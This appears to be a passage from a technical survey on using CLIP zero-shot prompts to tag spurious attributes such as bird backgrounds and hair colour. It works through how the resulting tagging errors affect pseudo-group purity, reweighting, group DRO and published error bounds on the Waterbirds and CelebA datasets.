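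Only Ghosal and Li give the accuracy for every group: 97.3% for landbirds on land, 88.6% for landbirds on water, 83.9% for waterbirds on land and 98.3% for waterbirds on water. The 97.0% in the table is the average of these figures, weighted by group size. For CelebA, they say only that CLIP did about as well as a tagger trained with some attribute labels.

Jiang and colleagues measured hair colour as the class, but CLIP compares the same prompts with the same images when hair colour is the attribute. Their figures therefore also apply to tagging hair colour to train a gender classifier. They are much lower than the figures for gender and vary more between models. Worst-group accuracy on hair colour was 78.1% with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 69.6% with CLIP ResNet-101. Two similar models, ALIGN and BLIP, reached 75.9% and 64.5%.

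### Why the Waterbirds figures differ

Across three papers, worst-group accuracy in tagging the Waterbirds background ranges from 68.1% to 90.55%. The papers may not have tagged the same images, and the worst group may differ between them.

Ghosal and Li probably tagged the training set, which has 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. Their accuracies for these groups, 83.9% and 88.6%, correspond to whole numbers of images (47 of 56 and 163 of 184), as training-set accuracies must. Jiang and colleagues also tested two other ways of labelling the background, each with two models. Their four accuracies for waterbirds on land correspond to 10, 9, 32 and 3 of 56 images, so these probably come from the training set too.

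CLIP's 72.0% and 68.1% in the same comparison don't correspond to a whole number of images in either minority group. If CLIP tagged the same training images, its worst group must have been one of the two large groups, landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. Ghosal and Li instead found the lowest accuracies in the minority groups.

A different cut-off between the two prompts could explain this. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the scores for the two backgrounds lie about 3.1 standard deviations apart. Moving the cut-off by 1.3 standard deviations towards the "land" scores would lower the accuracy for landbirds on land from 97.3% to 72%, even though CLIP separated the backgrounds just as well. Explaining the accuracy for waterbirds on water would require a move of 1.5 standard deviations in the other direction. Both the wording of the prompts and the choice of model can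 shift the cut-off this way. If this is the cause, a better cut-off would recover most of the lost accuracy.

The 90.55% that Setlur and colleagues report doesn't match either minority group in the training set, so it comes from a large group or from other images. If it comes from other images, some of its difference from 83.9% could be due to chance. With 56 images, each one changes the accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and 47 correct tags are compatible with a true accuracy from about 72% to 91%. A low figure in a group of a thousand images or more can't be explained by chance.

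The CelebA figures for gender agree much more closely. Jiang and colleagues got 97.1% and 95.8% from two quite different networks, and Setlur and colleagues got 95.01%. When CLIP separates the values of an attribute widely, a misplaced cut-off causes fewer errors, so the choice of prompt and model matters less.

### From accuracy to purity

Machine-learning researchers often call the tagging accuracy within a group its recall and the purity of a pseudo group its precision. The two can differ greatly when the groups are unequal in size.

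The class label is always correct, so a wrong tag can only move an image to the other pseudo group of the same class. Let $n_{y,a}$ be the number of images with class $y$ and attribute value $a$, and $r_{y,a}$ the tagging accuracy in that group. With two attribute values, $a$ and $b$, the purity of the pseudo group for $y$ and $a$ is

$$\text{purity}(y,a) = \frac{n_{y,a}\, r_{y,a}}{n_{y,a}\, r_{y,a} + n_{y,b}\,(1 - r_{y,b})}$$

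The numerator counts the images that belong in the pseudo group, and the denominator also includes the images placed there by mistake. The next table applies the formula to the accuracies that Ghosal and Li report.

| Pseudo group | True members | False members | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, tagged "land" | 3,404 | 21 | 99.4% |
| Landbird, tagged "water" | 163 | 94 | 63% |
| Waterbird, tagged "land" | 47 | 18 | 72% |
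| Waterbird, tagged "water" | 1,039 | 9 | 99.1% |

CLIP gave the wrong tag to only 142 of the 4,795 images, or 3.0%, but more than a third of the landbirds it tagged "water" were on land. This happened because the usual background in each class is about 19 times as common as the other one. If CLIP mistags 1% of the larger group, it adds wrong images equal to 19% of the smaller group's true size. If it mistags 5%, about half of the images in the minority pseudo group don't belong there, even if CLIP finds nearly every true member.

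Accuracy in the majority groups therefore matters as much as accuracy in the minority groups. CLIP was less accurate on waterbirds on land (83.9%) than on landbirds on water (88.6%). The pseudo group for waterbirds on land is still purer, because CLIP mistagged fewer waterbirds on water than landbirds on land.

Purity also depends on the set of images used to measure it. On the evenly split Waterbirds test set, the same four accuracies would give a purity of 97% for landbirds on water and 98% for waterbirds on land. Someone with attribute labels only for a balanced set should measure the accuracies on that set and put them into the formula with the training set's group sizes. If those sizes are unknown, the number of images with each tag gives a rough estimate.

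Readers can calculate a lower limit on purity even if a paper reports only the worst-group accuracy, because every other group's accuracy is at least that high. Setlur and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 90.55% on Waterbirds. If that also holds for the training set, the lower limit is only about 34% for each minority pseudo group, though the actual purity may be much higher.

If the worst-group accuracy of 72.0% from Jiang and colleagues comes from one of the two large groups, CLIP gave the wrong background to about 980 landbirds on land or about 296 waterbirds on water. At most 16% of the images in that class's minority pseudo group would then belong there, even if CLIP had found every true member. This rests on the inference that the worst group was a large one, which a user with the same prompts could check in a minute by counting the tags. About 1,100 water tags among landbirds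 would be a clear warning, because few landbirds in the dataset should be on water.

### Purity on CelebA

On CelebA, blond men are the hardest pseudo group to keep pure. The dataset has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women, so a 1% error rate among the women adds 229 false members. With an accuracy of at least 97.1% in every group, CLIP would correctly label at least 1,347 blond men and mislabel at most 664 blond women as men, for a purity of at least 67%. Minimum purity falls to 58% at an accuracy of 95.8% and to 54% at 95.01%. Dark-haired people are almost evenly divided between men and women, so their purity is about 97% or higher even at the lowest accuracy limit that ViT-L/14 reached in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

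Tagging hair colour is much harder. When the class is gender, CLIP can wrongly place any of the 66,874 dark-haired men among the blond men. If ViT-L/14 had its average accuracy of 85.8% in every group, it would find 1,190 of the blond men but also tag about 9,500 dark-haired men as blond. Only about one in nine images in the pseudo group would belong there. For a purity of 50%, CLIP would have to tag more than 98% of the dark-haired men correctly.

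Blond men are the smallest group in both tasks. When hair colour is known, CLIP has to identify them by gender among 24,267 blond people. When gender is known, it has to identify them by hair colour among 68,261 men, and it recognises hair colour less well than gender.

### Taggers trained on attribute labels

Ghosal and Li compared CLIP with an ordinary supervised network and with SSA's semi-supervised tagger. They trained one version of each of these two taggers on attribute labels from the whole Waterbirds validation set and another on labels from 5% of it. The purities below follow from the taggers' accuracies and the sizes of the training groups.

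| Tagger | Worst-group accuracy | Share of wrong tags | Purity, landbirds on water | Purity, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no labels | 83.9% | 3.0% | 63% | 72% |
| Supervised, all labels | 92.8% | 4.4% | 51% | 63% |
| Semi-supervised, all labels | 92.8% | 4.9% | 49% | 58% |
| Supervised, 5% of labels | 89.4% | 10.1% | 32% | 35% |
| Semi-supervised, 5% of labels | 83.7% | 13.7% | 23% | 42% |

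CLIP has much lower worst-group accuracy than the taggers with all the labels, but higher purity than every other tagger in both minority groups. The trained taggers find more of the minority images but also mislabel more majority images as minority ones. This is because the supervised tagger's training oversamples rare kinds of image and SSA draws equal numbers from each group, which makes both more likely to predict the rarer background.

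A different cut-off would change the balance between accuracy and purity for any of these taggers. To compare them without this effect, one can convert the accuracies into the distance between the average scores for the two backgrounds, as in the bell-curve model. This distance is 3.1 standard deviations in both classes for CLIP, 3.3 to 3.5 for the taggers trained on the whole validation set, and 2.6 to 3.1 for those trained on 5% of it. CLIP therefore separates the backgrounds almost as well as the taggers trained on the whole set and at least as well as those trained on 5%. The estimate for waterbirds is rough because it depends on 56 images.

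Some taggers had very few labels to learn from. Nam and colleagues report that with 10% of the Waterbirds validation set, their tagger trained on 58 labelled images, six of them from the smallest group.

On CelebA, SSA's adaptive thresholds raised accuracy for blond men but lowered it for blond women, so accuracy and purity conflict again. With 5% of the validation labels, changing from a fixed threshold to adaptive ones raised accuracy for blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%. If the reported accuracies hold for the whole training set, the change lowered the purity of the blond-men pseudo group from 72% to 39% with 5% of the labels, and from 79% to 51% with 10%.

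CLIP's gender tags are better than those from SSA's adaptive thresholds in both accuracy and purity. Its accuracy for blond men was at least 97.1% with ViT-L/14, and its pseudo group was at least 67% pure. SSA's fixed threshold may have given a purer group, at 72% to 79%, but it missed about a quarter to a third of the blond men.

### Clusters and classification errors

Other methods try to find the groups without attribute labels or a description of the attribute. Jiang and colleagues tested two of them on image features from the same CLIP models. The first, k-means clustering, divides the images into as many clusters as the attribute has values. The second trains an ordinary classifier to predict each image's class, then treats the images it misclassifies in each class as that class's minority group. The table gives worst-group tagging accuracy in percent.

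| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, ViT-L/14 | 17.9 | 62.4 | 13.3 |
| K-means, ResNet-50 | 57.1 | 95.5 | 16.8 |
| Classification errors, ViT-L/14 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 40.3 |
| Classification errors, ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
| CLIP with prompts, ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 97.1 | 85.3 |
| CLIP with prompts, ResNet-50 | 68.1 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

With two attribute values, random tags would be right about half the time in every group. An accuracy of 17.9% therefore means that the clusters were based on something other than the background, possibly the bird. Clusters that separate waterbirds from landbirds give tags that match the background in the majority groups but are wrong in the minority groups.

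Clustering works when the attribute is the main difference between the images. With ResNet-50, it labeled gender almost as accurately as CLIP did with prompts (95.5% against 95.8%). With ViT-L/14, its accuracy dropped to 62.4% on the same faces. Without attribute labels, a user has no easy way to tell whether the clustering was accurate.

Tagging images by their classification errors fails if the classifier learns its training images too well. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly, so this method would have found none of them. With ResNet-50 features, Jiang and colleagues found three. The method also assumes that one attribute value is rare in each class, which is not true of dark-haired people in CelebA.

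### Making a classifier more biased on purpose

Classification errors become more useful if the classifier relies on the spurious attribute as much as possible. Zhu and colleagues achieve this in Project-Probe-Aggregate by removing information about the class from CLIP's image features. They write a prompt such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class and stack the text embeddings as the rows of a matrix $Z$. They then multiply each image's features by

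$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1} Z$$

This matrix removes the part of the features that lies in the directions of the class names and leaves the rest unchanged. A linear classifier then predicts the class from what remains. Much of the direct evidence for "waterbird" is gone, but the features still contain information about the water, so the classifier depends on it more.

Zhu and colleagues show why in a linear regression, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the spurious feature before the removal and $\gamma'$ the weight after it:

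$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s}$$

Here $r_s$ is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining features can't predict, and $r_o$ is the part of the removed features' contribution to the prediction that the remaining features can't predict. If $r_s$ and $r_o$ are positively correlated, the fraction is positive and the weight on the spurious feature grows. Water and waterbirds are usually positively correlated, but the equation does not guarantee that $r_s$ and $r_o$ are, because the correlation could disappear once the remaining features are taken into account.

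They compared their method with two others on the Waterbirds training set, using CLIP's ResNet-50. The method from *Just Train Twice* picks out the images that an ordinary classifier gets wrong, with settings that make the classifier more biased. The contrastive adapter method picks out the images that CLIP gets wrong when it classifies the birds from text prompts. The table gives the results for the worst group, the 56 waterbirds on land. Each recall corresponds to a whole number of these birds, and the number of images picked out can be calculated from recall and precision.

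| Method | Recall | Precision | Found, of 56 | Images picked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapter | 46.4% | 15.6% | 26 | about 167 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 78.6% | 24.1% | 44 | about 183 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 80.4% | 44.3% | 45 | about 102 |

The precision presumably counts only waterbirds. If it also counted landbirds, perfect tags for both minority groups would have a precision of only 23%, because 184 of the 240 images would be landbirds on water.

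Like *Just Train Twice*, Jiang and colleagues use the errors of an ordinary classifier, but one version found three of the waterbirds on land and the other found 44. The settings and the length of training evidently matter a great deal, and choosing them well normally requires some images with attribute labels.

The CLIP tags of Ghosal and Li are better than Project-Probe-Aggregate's on both measures, with 47 waterbirds on land among 65 tagged images. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the CLIP versions may differ. CLIP tags can also be worse if the cut-off is bad. Those of Jiang and colleagues have a purity of at most 16%, as worked out above, well below Project-Probe-Aggregate's 44.3%. Project-Probe-Aggregate needs only the class names, so it can help when nobody knows what the spurious attribute is. But its errors may include waterbirds that are small, blurred or partly hidden,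 whatever the background.

### Errors in the reference labels

All these accuracies measure agreement with reference labels, which can be wrong or unclear. In Waterbirds, the reference label records which kind of photograph the researchers used as the background, not what a person would see in the finished image. A photograph of a lake often includes trees and a shore, and Ghosal and Li show examples from the dataset whose backgrounds contain both land and water. None of these papers gives a count of such images.

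Mixed backgrounds could make CLIP's pseudo groups look less pure than they are. If 30 of the 94 landbirds that CLIP wrongly tagged "water" do have visible water behind them, counting those tags as correct would raise that pseudo group's purity from 63% to 75%. Tags based on what is visible may even be better for retraining, because the classifier can only learn to rely on water that appears in the image.

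Reference errors have the largest effect on the smallest groups, for the same reason that tagging errors do. If CelebA's annotators had recorded 1% of the blond women as men, these 229 images would make up about a sixth of the 1,387 recorded blond men, and a perfect tagger would score about 83% in that group. CLIP agreed with the annotators on at least 97.1% of the recorded blond men, so at most about 3% of them can be mislabelled women, unless CLIP made some of the same mistakes as the annotators.

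The hair colour labels are more doubtful. Dark blond shades into light brown, and lighting can change how hair looks. If annotators had called 1% of the dark-haired men blond, those mistakes would make up nearly half of the men recorded as blond. The "dark" category is also unclear, because Nam and colleagues call it "non-blond", which would include grey hair and bald heads. A prompt about dark hair describes these images poorly, so some of the disagreement about hair colour may come from the definition rather than from CLIP's ability to recognise hair colour.

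On MetaShift, the two CLIP models had almost the same worst-group accuracy, 85.3% and 84.9%, although one is much stronger on most other tasks. Ambiguous images, such as a cat on a balcony or a dog photographed through a window, or wrong reference labels would produce this pattern, and a poor pair of prompts could too. Checking the images where both models disagree with the reference labels would show which explanation is right.

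When reference labels contain errors, even a very good tagger gets a lower score. If the tags are right for a share $r$ of the images, the reference labels are right for a share $q$, and their errors are independent, then they agree on a share

$$rq + (1-r)(1-q)$$

When an attribute has two values, tags that are 97% accurate and reference labels that are 95% accurate agree on 92.3% of the images. Treating the reference labels as correct would therefore put the tagger's error rate at 7.7%, more than twice the true 3%.

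### Checking the tags by hand

A new dataset usually has no reference labels, so the user has to check a sample of the tags by hand. As with choosing a cut-off, a simple random sample would include too few images from the small groups, so it is better to sample each pseudo group separately:

1. Write down what each attribute value means, including what to do with mixed cases such as a shoreline.
2. Sort the images by class and tag, and draw a random sample from each pseudo group.
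3. Mix the samples together and hide the tags, so that CLIP's answer can't influence the person labelling.
4. Label each image with one of the attribute values or "unclear".
5. Have a second person label some of the same images. If the two often disagree, the definition needs work before the accuracy means much.
6. Calculate the purity of each pseudo group, once with the unclear images counted as wrong and once without them.

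The number of images to label depends on how precise the estimate should be. For a margin of error $m$ with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2\, p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected purity. Setting $p = 0.5$ gives the largest number and is the safe choice if the purity is unknown. A small pseudo group needs fewer images, because the sample covers much of it. If the pseudo group contains $N$ images, the number becomes

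$$n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/N}$$

The next table gives the results for $p = 0.5$. The first two sizes are those of CLIP's minority pseudo groups in Waterbirds, and the third is close to the number of blond people in CelebA whom CLIP might tag "male".

| Size of the pseudo group | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 56 |
| 257 | 71 | 155 |
| 2,000 | 92 | 323 |
| Very large | 97 | 385 |

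Labeling the 323 CelebA images would take about 16 minutes at three seconds an image. For the 65 waterbirds tagged "land", labeling them all makes more sense.

These samples show how many false members a minority pseudo group has, but not how many minority images are missing from it. The missing ones are in the majority pseudo group of the same class. If $M_a$ images of a class have tag $a$ and a share $P_a$ of them truly have that value, and if $M_b$ images have the other tag and a share $Q_b$ of these also truly have value $a$, then the tagging accuracy for the true group is

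$$r_a = \frac{M_a P_a}{M_a P_a + M_b Q_b}$$

This is harder to estimate, because $Q_b$ is small and $M_b$ is large. Suppose a user labels all 65 waterbirds tagged "land" and finds 47 on land, then labels 300 of the 1,048 tagged "water" and finds three more on land. Scaled up to all 1,048, the three become about 10, which gives an accuracy of 82%. But three in a sample of 300 are compatible with 3 to about 30 in the whole pseudo group, so the accuracy could be between 61% and 94%. Even if the user found none in the sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is $3/n$ when a sample of $n$ images contains no errors.

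To narrow the range, the user can split the majority pseudo group into images close to the cut-off and images far from it, and label a larger share of the close ones, where most of the missing minority images should be. The user then needs to estimate the errors in each part separately, scaling up by that part's size, because pooling the raw counts would overstate the number of errors.

On a dataset as small as Waterbirds, the user can correct the tags while checking them. Labelling all 322 images in CLIP's two minority pseudo groups by hand would take about 16 minutes. This would remove the 112 false members, which are 79% of CLIP's tagging errors, and leave only the 30 minority images that CLIP missed.

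## How wrong tags change the training weights

Reweighting balances whatever groups the user supplies. CLIP's tags define pseudo groups, each a mixture of two true groups, so balancing the pseudo groups leaves the true groups with unequal weights. The size of this imbalance is determined by the purities of the pseudo groups.

### The weight each true group receives

Suppose that each of the two pseudo groups in a class gets half of the class's weight, spread evenly over its images. Let $P_a$ be the purity of the pseudo group for attribute value $a$, and $P_b$ the purity of the other one. Images that truly have value $a$ make up a share $P_a$ of the first pseudo group and a share $1-P_b$ of the second. Their share of the class's weight is therefore

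$$w_a = \tfrac{1}{2}P_a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P_b)$$

With the tagging accuracies that Ghosal and Li report, 47 of the 65 waterbirds tagged "land" are on land, and so are 9 of the 1,048 tagged "water". This gives

$$w_{\text{land}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{47}{65} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{9}{1048} = 0.362 + 0.004 \approx 0.37$$

| Share of the class's weight | Ordinary training | CLIP's tags | True labels |
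|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 37% | 50% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 32% | 50% |

Nearly all of the 37% comes from the first term, so a minority group's share is roughly half the purity of its pseudo group.

Inverse-size reweighting multiplies the loss of a waterbird tagged "land" by 74 and the loss of one tagged "water" by 4.6. The correct factors are 86 and 4.5, so the 47 waterbirds on land that CLIP tagged correctly get nearly the right weight. The weights are further off for the 18 waterbirds on water that CLIP tagged "land". They make up under 2% of their true group but get 22% of its weight, and a network may memorise images weighted this heavily.

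Even so, the background becomes much less predictive of the class. Images whose background matches the bird carry 95% of the weight in the original training data and about 66% after reweighting with CLIP's tags. With true labels they would carry 50%, and the background would not help predict the class.

In the least-squares example from the section on recognising the attribute, with a noise level of $\sigma_r = 1$, the fitted classifier is right on about 0.01% of minority images after ordinary training, 74% after reweighting with CLIP's tags, and 84% after reweighting with true labels. The tags close only two thirds of the gap in weights but achieve almost nine tenths of the possible gain in accuracy, because the first corrections to a very unbalanced dataset improve accuracy the most.

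Less accurate tags can leave the weights almost unchanged. On CelebA, when the class is hair colour and CLIP tags gender with at least 97.1% accuracy, blond men's share of the blond class's weight rises from 6% to at least 34%. But if the class is gender and CLIP tags hair colour with 85.8% accuracy in every group, blond men's share of the men's weight rises only from 2% to 6%.

A user who has estimated the purities from a hand-checked sample can correct for them. To give the minority group half of the class's weight, its pseudo group needs a share of

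$$q = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-(1-P_b)}{P_a+P_b-1}$$

This comes to 69% for waterbirds tagged "land" and 79% for landbirds tagged "water". The correction needs a purity of at least 50%, and it also gives more weight to the wrongly tagged images. No one seems to have tested it on CLIP's tags.

### Random errors

Tagging errors are random if every image in a true group has the same chance of a wrong tag. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analysed the simplest case, in which each attribute label flips with the same probability $e$ in every group. If the minority group makes up a share $q_0$ of its class, balancing the noisy groups gives it the share

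$$w(e) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(1-e)\,q_0}{(1-e)\,q_0+e(1-q_0)} + \frac{e\,q_0}{e\,q_0+(1-e)(1-q_0)}\right]$$

Without errors this is one half. With $e = 0.5$ the labels carry no information, and the share returns to $q_0$.

Their Theorem 3.7 relates accuracy to the weights, assuming unlimited data, a linear classifier with squared loss, two equally common classes, and groups with different means but the same spread. Under these conditions, worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as $e$ rises, reaching that of ERM at $e = 0.5$. Upweighting the small groups gives the same result as discarding images from the large ones. The proof shows that training on noisy groups amounts to ordinary training on a dataset with a different minority share.

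The next table shows the formula's results for a class with a 5% minority, as in Waterbirds. The last column shows the result of using each share in the least-squares example.

| Labels flipped at random | Minority's share of the class's weight | Accuracy on minority images in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 1% | 42% | 80% |
| 3% | 32% | 72% |
| 5% | 25% | 63% |
| 10% | 16% | 41% |
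| 20% | 9% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.01% |

CLIP's Waterbirds tags are wrong 3.0% of the time and give shares close to those in the 3% row. The decline is steep at first because the purity of the minority pseudo group falls quickly.

### Errors that follow the class or the image

Two taggers with the same overall error rate can produce very different weights. If 5% of the tags are flipped at random, the minority images still get a quarter of their class's weight. A tagger that chooses its tags from the bird alone is also wrong on 5% of images, but it leaves both minority pseudo groups empty. All the weight in each class then goes to the other pseudo group, so the minority's share stays at 5%.

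The purity formula uses separate figures for each group, so it accounts for errors that depend on the class but not for errors that depend on what else is in the image. Suppose that 47 of the 56 waterbirds on land stand in front of bamboo and nine in front of broadleaf trees, and that the land prompt mentions only bamboo. CLIP might then tag the 47 correctly and the nine incorrectly. Tagging accuracy would still be 84%, and the group as a whole would still get 37% of the class's weight.

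| How the tags are produced | Share of the waterbirds' weight on the nine broadleaf images |
|---|---|
| True labels | 8.0% |
| CLIP's tags, nine random misses | 5.9% on average |
| Ordinary training, no tags | 0.8% |
| CLIP's tags, all nine broadleaf images missed | 0.4% |

When CLIP misses birds at random, the ones it finds resemble the ones it misses, so the classifier can learn from them instead. But if CLIP systematically misses the broadleaf images, no similar images make up for the loss, and their share of the training weight is half what it would be in ordinary training. The retrained classifier could learn that bamboo is weak evidence of the bird's type and still treat broadleaf trees as evidence of a landbird.

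Some systematic errors do less harm than this. A picture with both a pond and trees is easy to mistag, but its background is also less likely to mislead the classifier, so giving it too little weight matters less. The harmful errors occur on images whose background CLIP tags as water but the classifier treats as land.

In *BARACK*, Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) trained a tagger on a few group labels and used its predictions in group DRO. They could prove that this beats ERM only with extra assumptions about the tagger's errors, such as that the errors are random within each true group. They also found that the tagger's real errors did not do substantially more harm than random errors at the same rates. This is reassuring, but their tagger learned from labelled examples from the same dataset. A pair of text prompts could more easily miss a whole type of background.

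### What changes under group DRO

Group DRO sets its weights from each group's loss, so contamination affects it in another way. If $L_a$ and $L_b$ are the losses of the two true groups in a class, and the errors are random, the pseudo group for $a$ has the loss

$$\hat L_a = P_a L_a + (1-P_a)L_b$$

Easier images that CLIP puts in a pseudo group by mistake lower the group's average loss. Suppose the true losses are 1.1 for landbirds on water, 0.05 for landbirds on land, 1.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water, so landbirds on water are doing worst. With the purities from Waterbirds, their pseudo group has a loss of 0.72, while the one for waterbirds on land has a loss of 0.75. Group DRO would therefore raise the weight of the wrong group.

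This need not be permanent. Subtracting the losses of the two pseudo groups in a class gives

$$\hat L_a - \hat L_b = (P_a + P_b - 1)(L_a - L_b)$$

The loss gap between the pseudo groups is 71% of the true gap for waterbirds and 63% for landbirds. If training continues until the pseudo groups have equal losses, the true groups do too. Group DRO can thus make up for impure groups by giving them more weight, which fixed weights can't do. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo et al., 2020) cites a related result that with only two protected groups, a stricter limit on the difference between the noisy groups is enough to control the difference between the true ones.

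In practice, training often stops before the losses are equal, and some groups are harder than others however much weight they get. Tagging errors are a particular problem when they are more common on hard images. If CLIP tends to tag dark, blurry photographs of landbirds "water", that pseudo group will keep a high loss for reasons unrelated to the background, and group DRO will keep adding weight to those photographs.

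*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrates the mechanism with wrong class labels. The training data had two groups of 450 examples and a minority group of 100, and 20% of the class labels in one of the large groups were wrong. The model was too simple to memorise the wrong labels, so this group's loss stayed the highest, and group DRO eventually gave it all the weight, leaving none for the minority group. A wrong tag is less harmful than a wrong class label because it doesn't train the classifier to predict the wrong class, but hard images in the wrong pseudo group could attract weight in the same way.

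### The error bound of Setlur and colleagues

Setlur and colleagues offer a guarantee for training with group DRO on zero-shot tags. Their Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst-group error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(C(\mathcal{F})\,K/\delta\big)}{n}} + \text{err}$$

Here $C(\mathcal{F})$ measures the complexity of the family of classifiers, $K$ is the number of groups, $n$ is the number of training images, and err is the tagger's error on the spurious attribute. The paper describes the first term as the oracle's error, so using tags instead of true labels would increase the error by at most the tagging error.

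The theorem is ambiguous about whether err is the overall error or the error in the worst group. The proof in Appendix B begins with quantities for single groups. It bounds the loss on a true group by the loss on images in both that group and its pseudo group, plus two mismatch terms. One is for images of the true group that the tagger puts in other groups, and the other is for images in the pseudo group that belong in other groups. The last step replaces the mismatch with the tagger's average error over the whole dataset, without justification.

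The step fails on Waterbirds. CLIP's overall error is only 3.0%, but 37% of the landbirds it tags "water" are on land. A classifier that gets every landbird on water wrong and every landbird on land right would have 100% error on the true group (landbirds on water) but only 63% on the pseudo group (landbirds tagged "water"). That is a difference of 37 points, while the theorem allows for 3.

Images that CLIP mistags can also make the worst-group error differ between pseudo groups and true groups. If a classifier gets only the nine waterbirds on land that CLIP tagged "water" wrong, its error is 0.9% in the worst pseudo group but 16% in the worst true group.

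The bound holds only up to a constant factor, and this factor has to be larger when the minority group is smaller, so no single value is large enough for every dataset. For example, a tagger that mistags all 56 waterbirds on land and nothing else has an overall error of 1.2%, but its tags are useless for that group.

The first term has a similar weakness. It shrinks as the total number of images grows, whereas Sohoni and colleagues' corresponding bound for group DRO depends on the number of images in the smallest group. Waterbirds has 4,795 images in total but only 56 in its smallest group, and using the smaller number makes a term of this form about nine times as large.

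A sounder version follows from a result by Wang and colleagues, who studied classifiers that must meet a fairness condition in every group, such as a limit on the error rate, when the group labels are noisy. They prove in Theorem 1 that a classifier that meets the condition on a noisy group can violate it on the true group by at most the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is the largest possible difference between the share of one group that falls in a set of images and the share of the other group that falls in the same set. For a true group and its pseudo group, it equals the share of the true group that the tagger missed or the share of the pseudo group that doesn't belong to the true group, whichever is larger.

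| Group | Missed by the tagger | Wrongly in the pseudo group | Largest possible difference in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2.7% | 0.6% | 2.7 points |
| Landbirds on water | 11.4% | 36.6% | 36.6 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 16.1% | 27.7% | 27.7 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.7 points |

Wang and colleagues also give a shortcut that uses only the share of the true group that has the wrong label. It requires the true and noisy groups to be the same size. CLIP's pseudo group for landbirds on water has 257 images, while the true group has 184, so the shortcut would give 11 points instead of the correct 37.

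A real classifier would reach these worst cases only by making the most harmful possible mistakes. Even so, the table shows that the main implication of Theorem 5.1 needs correcting, because lowering the overall tagging error does not help much unless it also makes the minority pseudo groups purer and more complete.

Wang and colleagues propose two training methods that account for the noise. The first requires the classifier to meet the condition on every distribution within a given distance of each noisy group. A distance of 37 points would make this method very cautious. The second uses a small sample with both true and noisy labels to estimate how often each noisy group contains members of each true group, then guards against the worst assignment of individual examples to true groups that fits those estimates. A hand-checked sample of CLIP's tags would provide these estimates. In two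 case studies, both methods met the conditions on the true groups on average, unlike training that treated the noisy labels as correct.

### Experiments with noisy groups

Ghosal and Li trained group DRO on Waterbirds with tags from five taggers, so we can compare tag quality with the final result. The weight shares in the table follow from the purities in the previous section and assume equal weight on the pseudo groups. The actual shares under group DRO can differ.

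| Source of the tags | Wrong tags | Weight share, landbirds on water | Weight share, waterbirds on land | Worst-group accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0% | 50% | 50% | 90.7% |
| CLIP | 3.0% | 32% | 37% | 87.6% |
| Supervised, all validation labels | 4.4% | 26% | 32% | 88.0% |
| Semi-supervised, all validation labels | 4.9% | 25% | 29% | 89.0% |
| Supervised, 5% of the labels | 10.1% | 16% | 18% | 87.5% |
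| Semi-supervised, 5% of the labels | 13.7% | 12% | 21% | 87.1% |

The share of wrong tags more than quadruples from CLIP to the last row, but worst-group accuracy falls by only half a point. Wrong tags evidently do much more harm in the least-squares example than in a real network trained with group DRO, which can add weight to an impure group. Ghosal and Li also selected the trained network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images with true labels, which limits the damage from wrong tags.

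The results follow the taggers' worst-group accuracy more closely than their purity. The two taggers that found at least 92.8% of every group produced the two best classifiers, although CLIP's pseudo groups were purer. This would make sense if group DRO can compensate for false members but not for minority images wrongly assigned to a large pseudo group. However, the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, which was 0.9 points for the true labels. The two semi-supervised results also match figures that Nam and colleagues had published, so the training may not have been identical.

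Zhu and colleagues compared inferred groups with true groups, using the same training method on features from CLIP's ResNet-50. They inferred the groups from a biased classifier's mistakes, so the errors in them are not random. Only 44.3% of the images assigned to the waterbirds-on-land group belonged there.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
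| Inferred groups | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| True groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Weighting these pseudo groups equally would give waterbirds on land about 23% of their class's weight. Less than half of the full correction was therefore enough to come within 2.5 points of the result with true groups.

They also added noise deliberately by picking a percentage of the training images at random and giving each a random pseudo-group label within its class. Worst-group accuracy stayed high while this percentage was below 10%. With two attribute values, about half of the random labels match the old ones, so randomizing 10% of the labels changes only about 5%. If the noise was added to their own Waterbirds pseudo groups, it would have lowered the purity for waterbirds on land from 44% to about 29%. The noise was random, so the test doesn't cover a tagger that misses one particular kind of image.

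Stromberg and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network and found that, with 5% of the attribute labels wrong, the leading methods that rely on these labels did worse than their own method, which uses none. Their method fits a linear classifier with a strong penalty on its weights, so that it keeps mainly the spurious features, and treats the images this classifier gets wrong as the minority. The methods that use noisy labels may still beat ERM by a wide margin. A 5% error rate is a demanding test for any method that sets its weights by group size, because when the minority is 5% of the data, half the images labelled as minority belong to the majority.

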